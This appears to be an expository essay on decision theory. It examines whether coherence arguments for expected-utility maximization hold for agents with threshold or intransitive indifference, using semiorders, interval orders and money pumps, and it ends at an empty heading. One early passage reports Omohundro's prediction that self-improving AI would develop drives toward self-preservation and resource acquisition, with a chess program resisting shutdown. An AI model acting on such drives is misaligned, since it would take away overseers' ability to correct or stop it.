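# Do coherence arguments for expected utility maximization survive intransitive indifference in bounded agents?

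## What are coherence arguments, and what is intransitive indifference?

Coherence arguments are arguments in decision theory and AI safety that a capable agent will act as if it maximizes expected utility. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an uncertain option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for general readers, gives the example of an agent that values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and toss a fair coin, then give the agent an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple's utility of 1, so an agent that maximizes expected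 utility accepts.

An agent has intransitive indifference when it has no preference between A and B, and none between B and C, but prefers A to C. This is common when agents notice large differences but not small ones. An agent with such preferences does not maximize expected utility in the standard sense. If the coherence arguments are sound, it is liable to lose things it values, and it should stop having these preferences as it becomes more capable.

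### The coherence argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that is not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Artificial agents that are capable enough will avoid dominated strategies.
3. So any artificial agent that is capable enough will be representable as an expected-utility maximizer.

A strategy is dominated if the agent could have chosen another that would leave it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples than if she had made no trades, so she has done badly no matter how much she likes oranges.

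"Representable" describes behaviour, and the agent need not have any numbers in its head. The same essay describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who would never put a price on a human life but spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. An observer who lists the options he took and refused will find some price per life, perhaps $500,000, that is consistent with all of those choices (leaving aside options too large for what remains of the budget).

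The argument appears to have entered the discussion of AI through Steve Omohundro, then head of a company working on self-improving software. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems which modify themselves to work better will converge on a single architecture, the one in John von Neumann's work on economics. Omohundro explained the reasoning more clearly in a talk that year, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Von Neumann and his successors had derived the maximization of expected utility from axioms. Omohundro thought this a poor basis for predicting machines, because an AI that arose in some complicated way need not obey any such axioms. A much stronger argument would show that an agent loses something by violating them. Omohundro called such a loss a "vulnerability", meaning anything that uses up the agent's resources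 with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

The simplest vulnerability is a circle of preferences. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore keeps driving around the Bay Area. Other vulnerabilities involve uncertainty, in bets with known odds (roulette) or without them (horse races), where a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent accepts and that loses money whatever the outcome. Omohundro gives an early form of the premise about dominated strategies when he says a theorem shows that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its preferences and a probability distribution for its beliefs.

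Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would avoid such losses. A bird once mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection removes such weaknesses only in situations that actually arise, and few birds have encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving system would look for its weaknesses in advance and would have an incentive to remove each one it found. Omohundro predicted that a rational machine of this kind would have four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Even a program built only to play chess would resist being shut down, because it can't win games when it isn't running. People who work on AI safety care whether the argument is sound because of predictions like these.

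*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which defends coherence arguments, acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. It argues that people will be unable to spot the lapses of a machine much more intelligent than they are, so from a human point of view the machine may as well be coherent. For an agent that overlooks small differences in value, this argument works only if people would overlook those differences too.

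### The four axioms

In the 1940s, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account of when an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Their theorem is about preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

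The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains the usual symbols. Weak preference, X ≽ Y, means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Indifference, X ~ Y, means that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold. In these symbols, the four axioms are as follows.

- **Completeness.** For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent either ranks any two lotteries or regards them as equally good.
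- **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A gamble with a small enough chance of the worst option still beats the middle one, and a gamble with a small enough chance of the best option still falls short of it.

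By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. In symbols, with p_X(o) for the probability of outcome o under X, the condition is

Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o).

The theorem needs all four, since an agent that violates any of them has no such function. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so preferences that follow the numbers must be complete and transitive.

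This theorem connects axioms with a numerical representation and does not involve losses or dominated strategies. The first premise of the coherence argument therefore needs a separate argument that breaking an axiom exposes the agent to a loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes the most systematic attempt in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which offers arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something just short of one for continuity. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences obey the axioms. The coherence argument is about what machines will actually be like, so it also needs the premise that advanced machines avoid such losses.

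### The money pump

A money pump is a sequence of offers, known in advance, that leaves an agent paying for what it could have kept for free. The classic pump works on a cycle of strict preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a newly appointed academic considers three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B, and B to C, because each step up in prestige is worth a slightly smaller salary. But C pays a lot more than A, so the academic prefers C to A. The dean, who knows these preferences, charges $20 for each exchange.

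| Exchange | Preference behind it | Contract held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | C ≻ A | C | $20 |
| C for B | B ≻ C | B | $40 |
| B for A | A ≻ B | A | $60 |

The academic again holds the contract first offered but has $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A money pump needs only one fee to leave the agent worse off. The pizza eater in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* pays a penny to exchange mushroom for pineapple, accepts onion and then mushroom at no charge, and ends with the original slice and one penny fewer. The pump does require the agent to be willing to pay something for what it prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two assumptions behind this requirement: that the goods can be combined with some other commodity, such as money, and that after any number of earlier trades the agent would still pay some non-zero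 amount for the next improvement. Gustafsson defends a similar principle. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, it prefers A by some margin, so it still prefers some souring of A to B. A souring of A, written A⁻, is a version of A that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The principle therefore implies that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B for some A⁻.

The agent must also know the whole sequence of offers beforehand, because losing money to someone who has better information need not reveal any fault in one's preferences. Yet this condition weakens the classic pump, because an agent that knows what is coming can use foresight and base its current choice on what it predicts it will choose later. In the version where the first two trades are free and only the last has a price, the agent would give up B for A⁻ at the last trade. It can foresee at the second trade that accepting B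 means ending with A⁻, so it keeps C, which it prefers to A⁻. The opening trade is therefore effectively a choice between C and A. The agent takes C, stops there, and has paid nothing.

Gustafsson answers by reordering the offers so that the agent can pay at the first step and would end up with something it likes less if it refused. This pump works against cyclic preferences even when the agent has foresight.

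There is a serious case against cycles in strict preference, but transitivity requires more than the absence of such cycles. It also applies to indifference, and the examples of the Bay Area driver and the 1955 academic don't count against an agent that violates transitivity only in its indifferences.

### Indifference that is not transitive

The standard example of such an agent is a coffee drinker described by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and quoted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010). The drinker prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five cubes. The drinker cannot taste a hundredth of a cube, and so is indifferent between each cup and the next.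 If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but the drinker prefers cup 0.

The economist W. E. Armstrong argued in 1939, before Luce, that indifference is not always transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits both of them and illustrates the problem with 1,000 cups, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. It classes the case as a sorites paradox, in which a long series of steps too small to matter leads from one thing to something plainly different.

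Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, added a mathematical theory of intransitive indifference. Economists ordinarily assume that indifference is transitive, which lets them sort all options into classes of equally good ones and draw indifference curves. Luce observed that this requires people to discriminate utility perfectly, which they cannot do. He therefore laid down axioms for a class of preferences with intransitive indifference, and showed that they are substantially equivalent to a theory in which each level of utility has a "just noticeable difference", the smallest change from that level that the person detects. This idea came from nineteenth-century experiments on perception, in which the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner studied how much brighter or heavier a stimulus must become before people notice.

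Gustafsson also uses the example of sugar in coffee, but adds a rule about health. The drinker compares cups with one, two and three lumps, cannot taste a difference of one lump, and prefers the sweeter cup when the difference is noticeable. When two cups taste the same, the drinker chooses the one with less sugar for the sake of health. The drinker therefore strictly prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle. Without the health rule, the drinker prefers three lumps to one and has no preference in the other two comparisons, so there is no cycle. The classic money pump therefore applies only to the drinker who follows the health rule.

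### Semiorders and interval orders

The simplest model of the drinker without the rule has a utility function u and a threshold δ (delta), the largest difference in value that the agent fails to act on. The agent has a strict preference exactly when the difference exceeds the threshold:

A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ.

A preference pattern of this form is a semiorder. When the values of two options differ by δ or less, the agent has no strict preference between them, which is called threshold indifference. When δ = 0, the model reduces to the ordinary one, in which the agent ranks any two options whose values differ.

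Strict preference is transitive in a semiorder, although indifference is not. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than δ, and u(B) exceeds u(C) by more than δ, so u(A) exceeds u(C) by more than 2δ, which implies A ≻ C. A semiorder also contains no cycles of strict preference. Utility falls at each step of a chain A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ …, so the chain cannot return to A.

A single threshold for every comparison is often unrealistic. Someone buying a house may have a precise idea of what one house is worth, after a full survey, and only a vague idea of another that they know from photographs. An interval order allows for this. As Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, define it, each option has a range of values with a lower end and an upper end, and the agent prefers A to B exactly when the whole of A's range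 lies above the whole of B's. The width of the range acts as the threshold. If u(B) is the lower end of B's range and δ(B) its width, the definition becomes

A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ(B).

An interval order differs from a semiorder only in that δ can vary between options. Every semiorder is therefore an interval order whose ranges all have the same width. Strict preference is transitive in both. An agent is a threshold agent if its strict preferences form a semiorder or an interval order.

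### Two forbidden patterns

We can't observe an agent's utilities and thresholds, so we want to tell from its preferences alone whether it fits these models. For a finite set of options, we only need to look for two small patterns. In the diagrams, a line means that the agent strictly prefers the upper option to the lower one, and options with no path of lines between them are unranked.

```
  two plus two            three plus one

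   A       B                 A
   |       |                 |
   A'      B'                B       D
                             |
                             C
```

In "two plus two", A ≻ A′ and B ≻ B′, but the agent ranks neither A nor A′ against B or B′. No interval order contains this pattern. The proof takes two lines:

- From A ≻ A′ and B ≻ B′ we have u(A) > u(A′) + δ(A′) and u(B) > u(B′) + δ(B′).
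- If u(A) ≥ u(B), then u(A) > u(B′) + δ(B′), so A ≻ B′. If u(B) > u(A), then u(B) > u(A′) + δ(A′), so B ≻ A′.

Either way, the agent ranks an option on the left against one on the right. But preferences of the forbidden kind are easy to imagine. A person might prefer a job as a musician with a bonus to the same job without one, and likewise for a job as a lawyer, but have no preference between any version of the music job and any version of the law job. No amount of imprecision about a single scale of value can produce these preferences.

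In "three plus one", A ≻ B ≻ C while D is unranked against all three. No semiorder contains it:

- From A ≻ B ≻ C we have u(A) > u(C) + 2δ.
- Since A is not preferred to D, u(D) ≥ u(A) − δ > u(C) + δ, so D ≻ C, and D is ranked after all.

An interval order can contain three plus one, because D's threshold may be larger than the others, as it might be if D is the house in the photographs. If A ranges from 4 to 4.5, B from 2 to 2.5, C from 0 to 0.5, and D from 0 to 4.5, then A lies above B, B lies above C, and D overlaps all three.

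The converse of these exclusions also holds. *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders* (Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk, 2017) sets out the results. Peter Fishburn proved that any finite pattern of transitive strict preference without two plus two is an interval order, a result Norbert Wiener had anticipated in 1914. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that a pattern with neither two plus two nor three plus one is a semiorder. Someone who knew only an agent's strict preferences could therefore check whether a threshold model fits by examining the options four at a time.

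In intermediate cases, the largest threshold is at most k times the smallest, for some whole number k. Fishburn showed that these interval orders are exactly those with no chain of k + 2 options that are all unranked against a single further option, and Boyadzhiyska and colleagues give a shorter proof. With k = 1, all the thresholds are equal, the forbidden chain has three options, and the order is a semiorder. With k = 2, an option may be unranked against a chain of three but not against a chain of four. The length of such chains therefore measures how uneven an agent's precision is.

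### High, Middle and Low

Suppose an agent has a threshold of δ = 1 and three options, High, Middle and Low, with values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.

| Comparison | Difference in value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High and Low | 1.2 | High ≻ Low |
| High and Middle | 0.6 | no strict preference |
| Middle and Low | 0.6 | no strict preference |

An agent that can estimate each value only to within half a unit cannot reliably rank two options whose values are within one unit of each other. Two differences that are each too small for the agent to notice can add up to one that it notices.

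If a lack of strict preference counts as indifference, transitivity is the axiom that fails here. The agent is indifferent between Low and Middle, so Low ≽ Middle, and indifferent between Middle and High, so Middle ≽ High. Transitivity would give Low ≽ High, but the agent strictly prefers High. No choice of utilities can make this agent an ordinary utility maximizer, because options between which it is indifferent would need equal utilities. Low and High would each have to equal Middle, and so would equal each other.

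Some philosophers would instead say that the agent has a preferential gap between Middle and each of the other options, meaning that it doesn't rank them, even as equally good. On that description, transitivity holds, because High ≽ Low is the only weak preference between different options, but completeness fails. Philosophers disagree about which description is right, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply on either, because it assumes both transitivity and completeness.

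The agent also violates independence when it compares lotteries. Suppose it values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' values and applies the same threshold of 1. It prefers High to Low. If a fair coin toss mixes each of them with Middle, the mixture with High is worth ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.9, and the mixture with Low is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. The difference has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the agent doesn't prefer the mixture with High. If each option has probability p in its mixture, the difference is 1.2p, and the agent keeps its preference only when p is greater than 5/6. Continuity is the only one of the four axioms that the agent satisfies on either description, because a difference greater than 1 stays greater than 1 when the probabilities change by a small enough amount.

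## Can a threshold agent still be given a utility function?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to an agent with a threshold, but similar theorems do. They represent the agent's preferences with a utility function and a threshold, for sure outcomes and, under further conditions, for gambles. Such a representation does not make the agent an expected-utility maximizer, though at least one maximizer shares all of its strict preferences.

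### Sure outcomes

Luce defined a semiorder without using numbers. Let X ~ Y mean that the agent strictly prefers neither option to the other. The definition, which Dalkıran (2021) restates in *Geçişsiz Kayıtsızlıklar* ("Intransitive Indifferences"), then comes down to three conditions:

1. The agent does not strictly prefer any option to itself.
2. If A ≻ B, B ~ C and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D.
3. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ~ D, then A ≻ D.

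The second condition excludes the pattern "two plus two", and the third excludes "three plus one". Both make sense for an agent with a threshold. Two strict preferences add up to a difference of more than two thresholds, and one indifference can reduce that by at most one threshold, so a difference of more than one threshold remains.

Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that preferences over a finite set of options satisfy the three conditions if and only if a utility function u and a single positive threshold δ represent them. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can always rescale u to make the threshold 1.

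When there are few options, many utility functions fit the agent's preferences. High, Middle and Low could have the values 1.9, 1 and 0, or 1.1, 0.2 and 0, instead of 1.2, 0.6 and 0. More options narrow the possibilities. Suppose that Luce's coffee drinker notices the difference between cups 51 places apart in the series, but not between cups 50 places apart. Cup 400 can be reached from cup 0 in seven steps of at least 51 places, each a strict preference, so the two cups differ in utility by more than 7δ. It can also be reached in eight steps of 50 places, each an indifference, so they differ by at most 8δ. These bounds depend on the threshold. If the drinker noticed every difference, the preferences would reveal only the order of the cups, because any increasing transformation of the utility function would fit equally well.

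If thresholds can differ between options, the first two conditions are enough. Preferences that satisfy them are called interval orders, and Fishburn developed their theory in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* (1970). *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) states the theorem for countable sets of options, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Preferences over such a set satisfy the first two conditions if and only if we can represent them by giving each option a range of values.

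The theorem about a constant threshold does not extend to all countable sets. Aleskerov and colleagues repeat Fishburn's counterexample, which consists of the whole numbers and one further option above them all. The numbers could be sums in dollars, for an agent that ignores differences of $1 or less, and the further option could be saving a life, which the agent prefers to any sum. These preferences satisfy all three conditions. The agent prefers $3 to $1, $5 to $3, and so on without end. Each step must raise utility by more than δ, so the utility of saving a life would have to exceed u($1) + nδ for every n, and no real number is that large.

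A threshold that shrinks as the sums grow does fit these preferences. For example, $n can have the range from 1 − 1/2ⁿ to 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and saving a life can have the value 1. Then the range for $n lies entirely above the range for $m exactly when n exceeds m by more than 1, and the value of saving a life lies above the range for every sum.

A constant threshold therefore rules out infinite bounded chains of strict preference, meaning endless climbs that stay below some option or endless descents that stay above one. On a countable set, every semiorder without such chains has a constant threshold. In *Unit representation of semiorders I*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) credit the first proofs of this to Manders (1981) and Beja and Gilboa (1992), and add a more elementary one. They also show that these chains cannot occur when a series of indifferences connects every two options, as it does with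 the cups of coffee. If m indifferences lead from A to B, the utilities of A and B differ by at most mδ, which leaves no room for an infinite chain between them.

An agent that chooses from finitely many options has no infinite chains. When there are infinitely many options, the condition is similar to the continuity axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which also rules out an outcome infinitely better than others.

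### The ranking behind the preferences

A threshold agent may have no preference between two options and still treat them differently when it compares each with a third. Suppose its threshold is 1, and options A, B and C are worth 0.6, 0 and −0.5. A and B differ by less than 1, so the agent has no preference between them. A exceeds C by 1.1, so the agent prefers A to C, but B exceeds C by only 0.5, so it has no preference between B and C. Someone who knew these preferences but not the numbers could infer that A is worth more than B.

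The ranking that results from such comparisons is the trace. A is at least as high as B in the trace if two things hold:

- the agent prefers A to every option to which it prefers B;
- the agent prefers to B every option that it prefers to A.

The trace is transitive by construction, and as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, the trace of a semiorder is also complete, meaning that it ranks any two options as level or one above the other. In the case of High, Middle and Low, the agent's single strict preference, for High over Low, is enough to rank all three. The agent prefers High to Low but does not prefer Middle to Low, so High is above Middle in the trace. It prefers High to Low but does not prefer High to Middle, so Middle is above Low.

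A threshold agent with a semiorder therefore has a complete and transitive ranking in its preferences, the trace, although it does not act on that ranking when it compares two close options directly. *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity* (Koida 2021) adopts Nishimura's proposal to treat the trace as the agent's welfare ranking, with the effects of its mistakes removed. An agent that knew its own preferences could also use the trace to choose A over B because A compares better with C, without measuring A or B any more finely. This requires suitable options for comparison. If A and B were the only options, the trace would rank them equally.

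An interval order has two traces, which are rankings derived from it. The first ranks each option by which others it is preferred to, and this depends on the lower end of its range. The second ranks each option by which others are preferred to it, and this depends on the upper end. Both traces are complete and transitive, as Fishburn proved (cited in Bosi and Estevan, 2024, *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions*), but they can rank the same options differently.

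The house in the photographs has a range of 0 to 4.5, and three surveyed houses have ranges of 4 to 4.5 (the best), 2 to 2.5 (the middle), and 0 to 0.5 (the worst). The middle house beats the worst one but the photographed house does not, so the first trace ranks the middle house above the photographed one. The best house beats the middle one but not the photographed one, so the second trace ranks them the other way. The buyer's strict preferences therefore don't determine whether the middle house or the photographed house is worth more.

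Aleskerov and colleagues prove that an interval order is a semiorder exactly when its two traces never put the same pair of options in opposite orders. A hidden ranking that covers every pair of options therefore exists only for agents whose precision is fairly even, though their threshold need not be constant. In the example of the dollars and the life, the thresholds shrink, but no range lies strictly inside another and the traces do not conflict.

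### Why independence has to go

The coherence argument is about expected utility, so a utility function for sure outcomes is not enough. The function must also be linear, meaning that the utility of a lottery is its expected utility:

u(pX + (1 − p)Z) = p u(X) + (1 − p) u(Z).

In the ordinary theory, this property comes mainly from the independence axiom. Fishburn's survey *Expected utility* derives linear utility from independence, continuity, and a ranking in which indifference is transitive. Fishburn showed in 1968 that a semiorder over lotteries that satisfies independence cannot have intransitive indifference. The natural adaptation to threshold agents, which replaces the transitive ranking with a semiorder and keeps the other two assumptions, therefore fails.

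Suppose an agent has the usual preferences over High, Middle and Low and satisfies independence. Consider a fair coin toss between High and Low.

- The agent prefers High to Low. If we mix both half and half with High, independence implies that it prefers High to the coin toss.
- If we mix both half and half with Low instead, independence implies that it prefers the coin toss to Low.
- So High ≻ coin toss ≻ Low. Since Low ~ Middle, the third condition for a semiorder implies High ≻ Middle.

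But the agent has no preference between High and Middle, so there is a contradiction. The same argument applies to any three options with A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C. Independence lets us insert strict preferences between any two options that the agent ranks, but an agent with a threshold can have only a limited number of them. The coin toss is worth 0.6, so an agent with a threshold of 1 does not in fact prefer High to it.

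Independence fails in a restricted way. Mixing High and Low with Middle made the agent's preference disappear because it shrank the difference between them, and any other common outcome would have the same effect. If two lotteries differ in expected utility by d, and each has probability p in a mixture with the same third lottery, the mixtures differ by pd. An agent with a constant threshold therefore has no preference between the mixtures when pd is below that threshold, even if it prefers one of the original lotteries to the other.

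- **A preference never reverses.** If d is positive, so is pd. The agent may stop preferring the mixture with High, but it will not start to prefer the mixture with Low.
- **Indifference survives.** If d is no larger than the threshold, neither is pd.
- **Mixing two strict preferences still works.** If A exceeds B by more than δ, and A′ exceeds B′ by more than δ, then any mixture of A and A′ exceeds the corresponding mixture of B and B′ by more than δ. If the two differences are 1.2 and 1.4, for example, a coin toss gives a difference of 1.3.

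People often break independence in a different way. Fishburn's survey describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most of 94 respondents violated the axiom. A threshold cannot explain the reversals that such results typically involve, in which people prefer one lottery to another but switch their preference when both are mixed with the same outcome.

### Expected utility with a threshold

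Fishburn also left an open problem in 1968: under what conditions does an agent have a linear utility function and a constant positive threshold? Dalkıran, Dokumacı and Kara (2018), in *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation*, solved it. They found axioms that hold for a semiorder over lotteries exactly when there are a linear u and a constant δ > 0 such that

X ≻ Y exactly when E[u(X)] > E[u(Y)] + δ,

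where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X. This is the counterpart, for semiorders, of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Dalkıran describes the difference geometrically. The lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle, with one outcome at each corner. For an ordinary maximizer, lotteries with the same expected utility lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle. A threshold thickens each line into a band, since the agent is indifferent between a lottery and everything within δ of it on either side. In the triangle with High, Middle and Low at its corners, the band around Middle covers the whole triangle.

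The axioms must include some form of independence to make utility linear, but they cannot impose it on strict preference. According to Koida, this theorem and an earlier one by Vincke impose it on the trace. Two lotteries that rank equally in the trace still rank equally after each is mixed half and half with the same third lottery. *Another characterization of expected Scott-Suppes Utility Representation* (Yıldız, 2021) gives a second characterization, which starts from known conditions for a constant threshold on uncountable sets and adds those necessary for linearity.

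Koida objects that we can observe preferences in choices much more readily than we can observe a trace. Koida's own theorem therefore uses conditions on the preferences themselves:

- **Order.** Strict preference is transitive, and the agent prefers no lottery to itself.
- **Continuity.** A strict preference survives any small enough change in the probabilities of a mixture.
- **Weakened independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third one may turn a strict preference into indifference but cannot reverse it, and it leaves indifference as it was.
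- **Convexity of strict preference.** Mixing two strict preferences gives a strict preference.
- **Balance.** If A ~ B, and the step from C to D shifts the same probabilities between the same outcomes as the step from A to B, then C ~ D.
- **Convexity of indifference.** If A ~ C and B ~ C, then every mixture of A and B is also indifferent to C.
- **Non-triviality.** The agent has at least one strict preference.

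Together these conditions give a linear utility function with a constant threshold. An ordinary maximizer also satisfies them, with a threshold of 0. Without the convexity of indifference, the threshold may depend on how two lotteries differ as well as on their expected utilities. An agent could then prefer a sure sum plus a dollar to the sum alone, but have no preference between either sum and a risky bet.

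The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, exactly as in the ordinary theory, and the threshold is fixed once we have chosen the unit. This is a large gain over the case of sure outcomes, where Middle could have any value within a threshold of both High and Low. With gambles we can measure it:

1. Start from the agent's preference for High over Low. Replace High with a gamble that yields Low with some probability and otherwise High. The preference lasts until that probability reaches 1/6, when the gamble is worth 5/6 × 1.2 = 1.
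2. Now replace High with a gamble that yields Middle with some probability and otherwise High. The preference lasts until that probability reaches 1/3, when the gamble is again worth 1.
3. It takes twice as much probability of Middle as of Low to cancel the preference, so Middle is half as far below High as Low is. Middle lies exactly halfway between them. The first step also shows that the threshold is 5/6 of the difference between High and Low.

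An agent that cannot distinguish Middle from either of the other outcomes thus reveals its exact utility for Middle by how it treats gambles. This assumes that the agent applies its threshold perfectly consistently, which a real agent with noisy estimates would not do.

Koida also concludes that the trace of such an agent is the ordinary ranking by expected utility. This holds in full only if the best and worst outcomes are at least two thresholds apart. In our example they are only 1.2 thresholds apart, and the trace ranks lotteries worth 0.9 and 0.3 equally. Neither lottery beats anything, because the worst outcome, Low, is worth 0, and nothing beats either of them, because the best outcome, High, is worth only 1.2. Adding an outcome worth −0.8 would extend the range to 2, and the trace would then separate any two lotteries with different expected utilities.

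### Thresholds that vary between gambles

Two earlier theorems came close to solving Fishburn's problem. *Linear Utility Functions on Semiordered Mixture Spaces* (Vincke 1980) obtains a linear utility function for semiorders over lotteries, but the threshold can vary from lottery to lottery, and Fishburn was looking for a constant one.

Nakamura (1988), in *Expected utility with an interval ordered structure*, dealt with interval orders. The theorem has three axioms besides the interval order itself: two independence axioms and a strong form of continuity. They are necessary and sufficient for a linear utility function u and a threshold function t, which is never negative and is also linear, such that

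X ≻ Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y) + t(Y).

Because t is linear, the threshold of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' thresholds, weighted by their probabilities. If a fair coin toss decides which of two houses someone gets, and the houses have thresholds of 4.5 and 0.5, the coin toss has a threshold of 2.5. Nakamura also gave conditions under which the threshold is constant, but Dalkıran points out that they allow the constant to be 0.

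Independence can fail in Nakamura's model too, but it depends on the common outcome. Suppose that A ≻ B, and the agent mixes each with Z, giving A and B the probability p. It keeps its preference exactly when

p(u(A) − u(B)) > p t(B) + (1 − p) t(Z).

If the agent can value Z precisely, then t(Z) = 0, so we can divide both sides by p and the preference survives in every mixture. If Z is as hard to value as everything else, with every threshold equal to 1, the condition for High and Low becomes 1.2p > 1, as before. So the models describe different limitations. In Nakamura's model, the agent can't value particular outcomes precisely, and this imprecision carries over to gambles that might yield them. With a constant threshold, the agent ignores differences between whole gambles unless they exceed a fixed amount.

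### Which maximizers agree with the agent?

We call an expected-utility maximizer compatible with a threshold agent if it prefers X to Y whenever the agent strictly prefers X to Y. Every agent that these theorems cover is compatible with at least one maximizer, namely the one with the agent's own utility function u and no threshold. If X ≻ Y, then the expected utility of X exceeds that of Y by more than the threshold, so this maximizer also prefers X.

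For an agent of Nakamura's kind there is a whole family of compatible maximizers, with utility functions u + λt for every λ from 0 to 1. All of these are linear, because u and t are. To see that they are compatible, suppose X ≻ Y. Then

u(X) + λt(X) ≥ u(X) > u(Y) + t(Y) ≥ u(Y) + λt(Y).

The first step holds because thresholds are never negative, the second because X ≻ Y, and the third because λ is at most 1. The maximizer with λ = 0 values every option at the lower end of its range, and the one with λ = 1 values every option at the upper end. If there are enough options for comparison, these two maximizers rank options as the two traces do. With λ = 0, the maximizer prefers the middle surveyed house to the photographed one (2 against 0). With λ = 1, it prefers the photographed house (4.5 against 2.5), and with λ = ½, both houses are worth 2.25. All of these maximizers are consistent with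 the buyer, who has no preference between the two houses. When the threshold is constant, adding λt raises every utility by the same amount, so every λ gives the same ranking.

There are usually other compatible maximizers, because the agent's strict preferences only partly restrict the utility function. Suppose a maximizer values High at 1.2 and Low at 0. The threshold agent prefers High to a gamble that gives Middle with probability just under 1/3 and Low otherwise. A compatible maximizer must share this preference, so a third of Middle's utility can be at most 1.2, and Middle is worth at most 3.6. The agent also prefers a gamble that gives High with probability just over 2/3 and Middle otherwise to a guarantee of Low, so Middle is worth at least −2.4. Every value between these limits is compatible with all the agent's strict preferences, so a compatible maximizer can value Middle much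 more than High or less than Low.

The limits tighten when the threshold is small compared with the differences in value between outcomes. Suppose that High, Middle and Low are worth 12, 6 and 0 and the threshold is still 1. The agent now prefers Middle to a gamble between High and Low if the chance of High is below 5/12, and prefers the gamble if that chance is above 7/12. A maximizer that values High at 12 and Low at 0 is compatible with these preferences only if it values Middle at between 5 and 7, which is within one threshold of the agent's own value.

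Being compatible with a maximizer is much weaker than being representable as one. Representation in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense requires that the agent prefer X to Y if and only if X has the higher expected utility. Compatibility requires only that X have the higher expected utility whenever the agent prefers it, so X may have the higher expected utility without being preferred. Aleskerov and colleagues call such a utility function a "one way" representation and note that we cannot recover the agent's preferences from it. They also prove that for a countable set of sure outcomes, such a function exists whenever strict preferences contain no cycle. For gambles the requirement is stronger, because the function must also be linear, but the threshold agents above all meet it.

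Compatibility also covers only strict preferences, but a threshold agent still has to choose when it is offered two options it does not rank. It might take Middle over High on one occasion, Low over Middle on another, and High over Low on a third. An observer who counted every choice as a preference would find a cycle, which no utility function fits. To see that the agent is compatible with a maximizer, the observer would have to know which choices expressed a preference, perhaps by offering the same choices again or by asking whether the agent would pay to have the other option.

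### Nearly optimal choices

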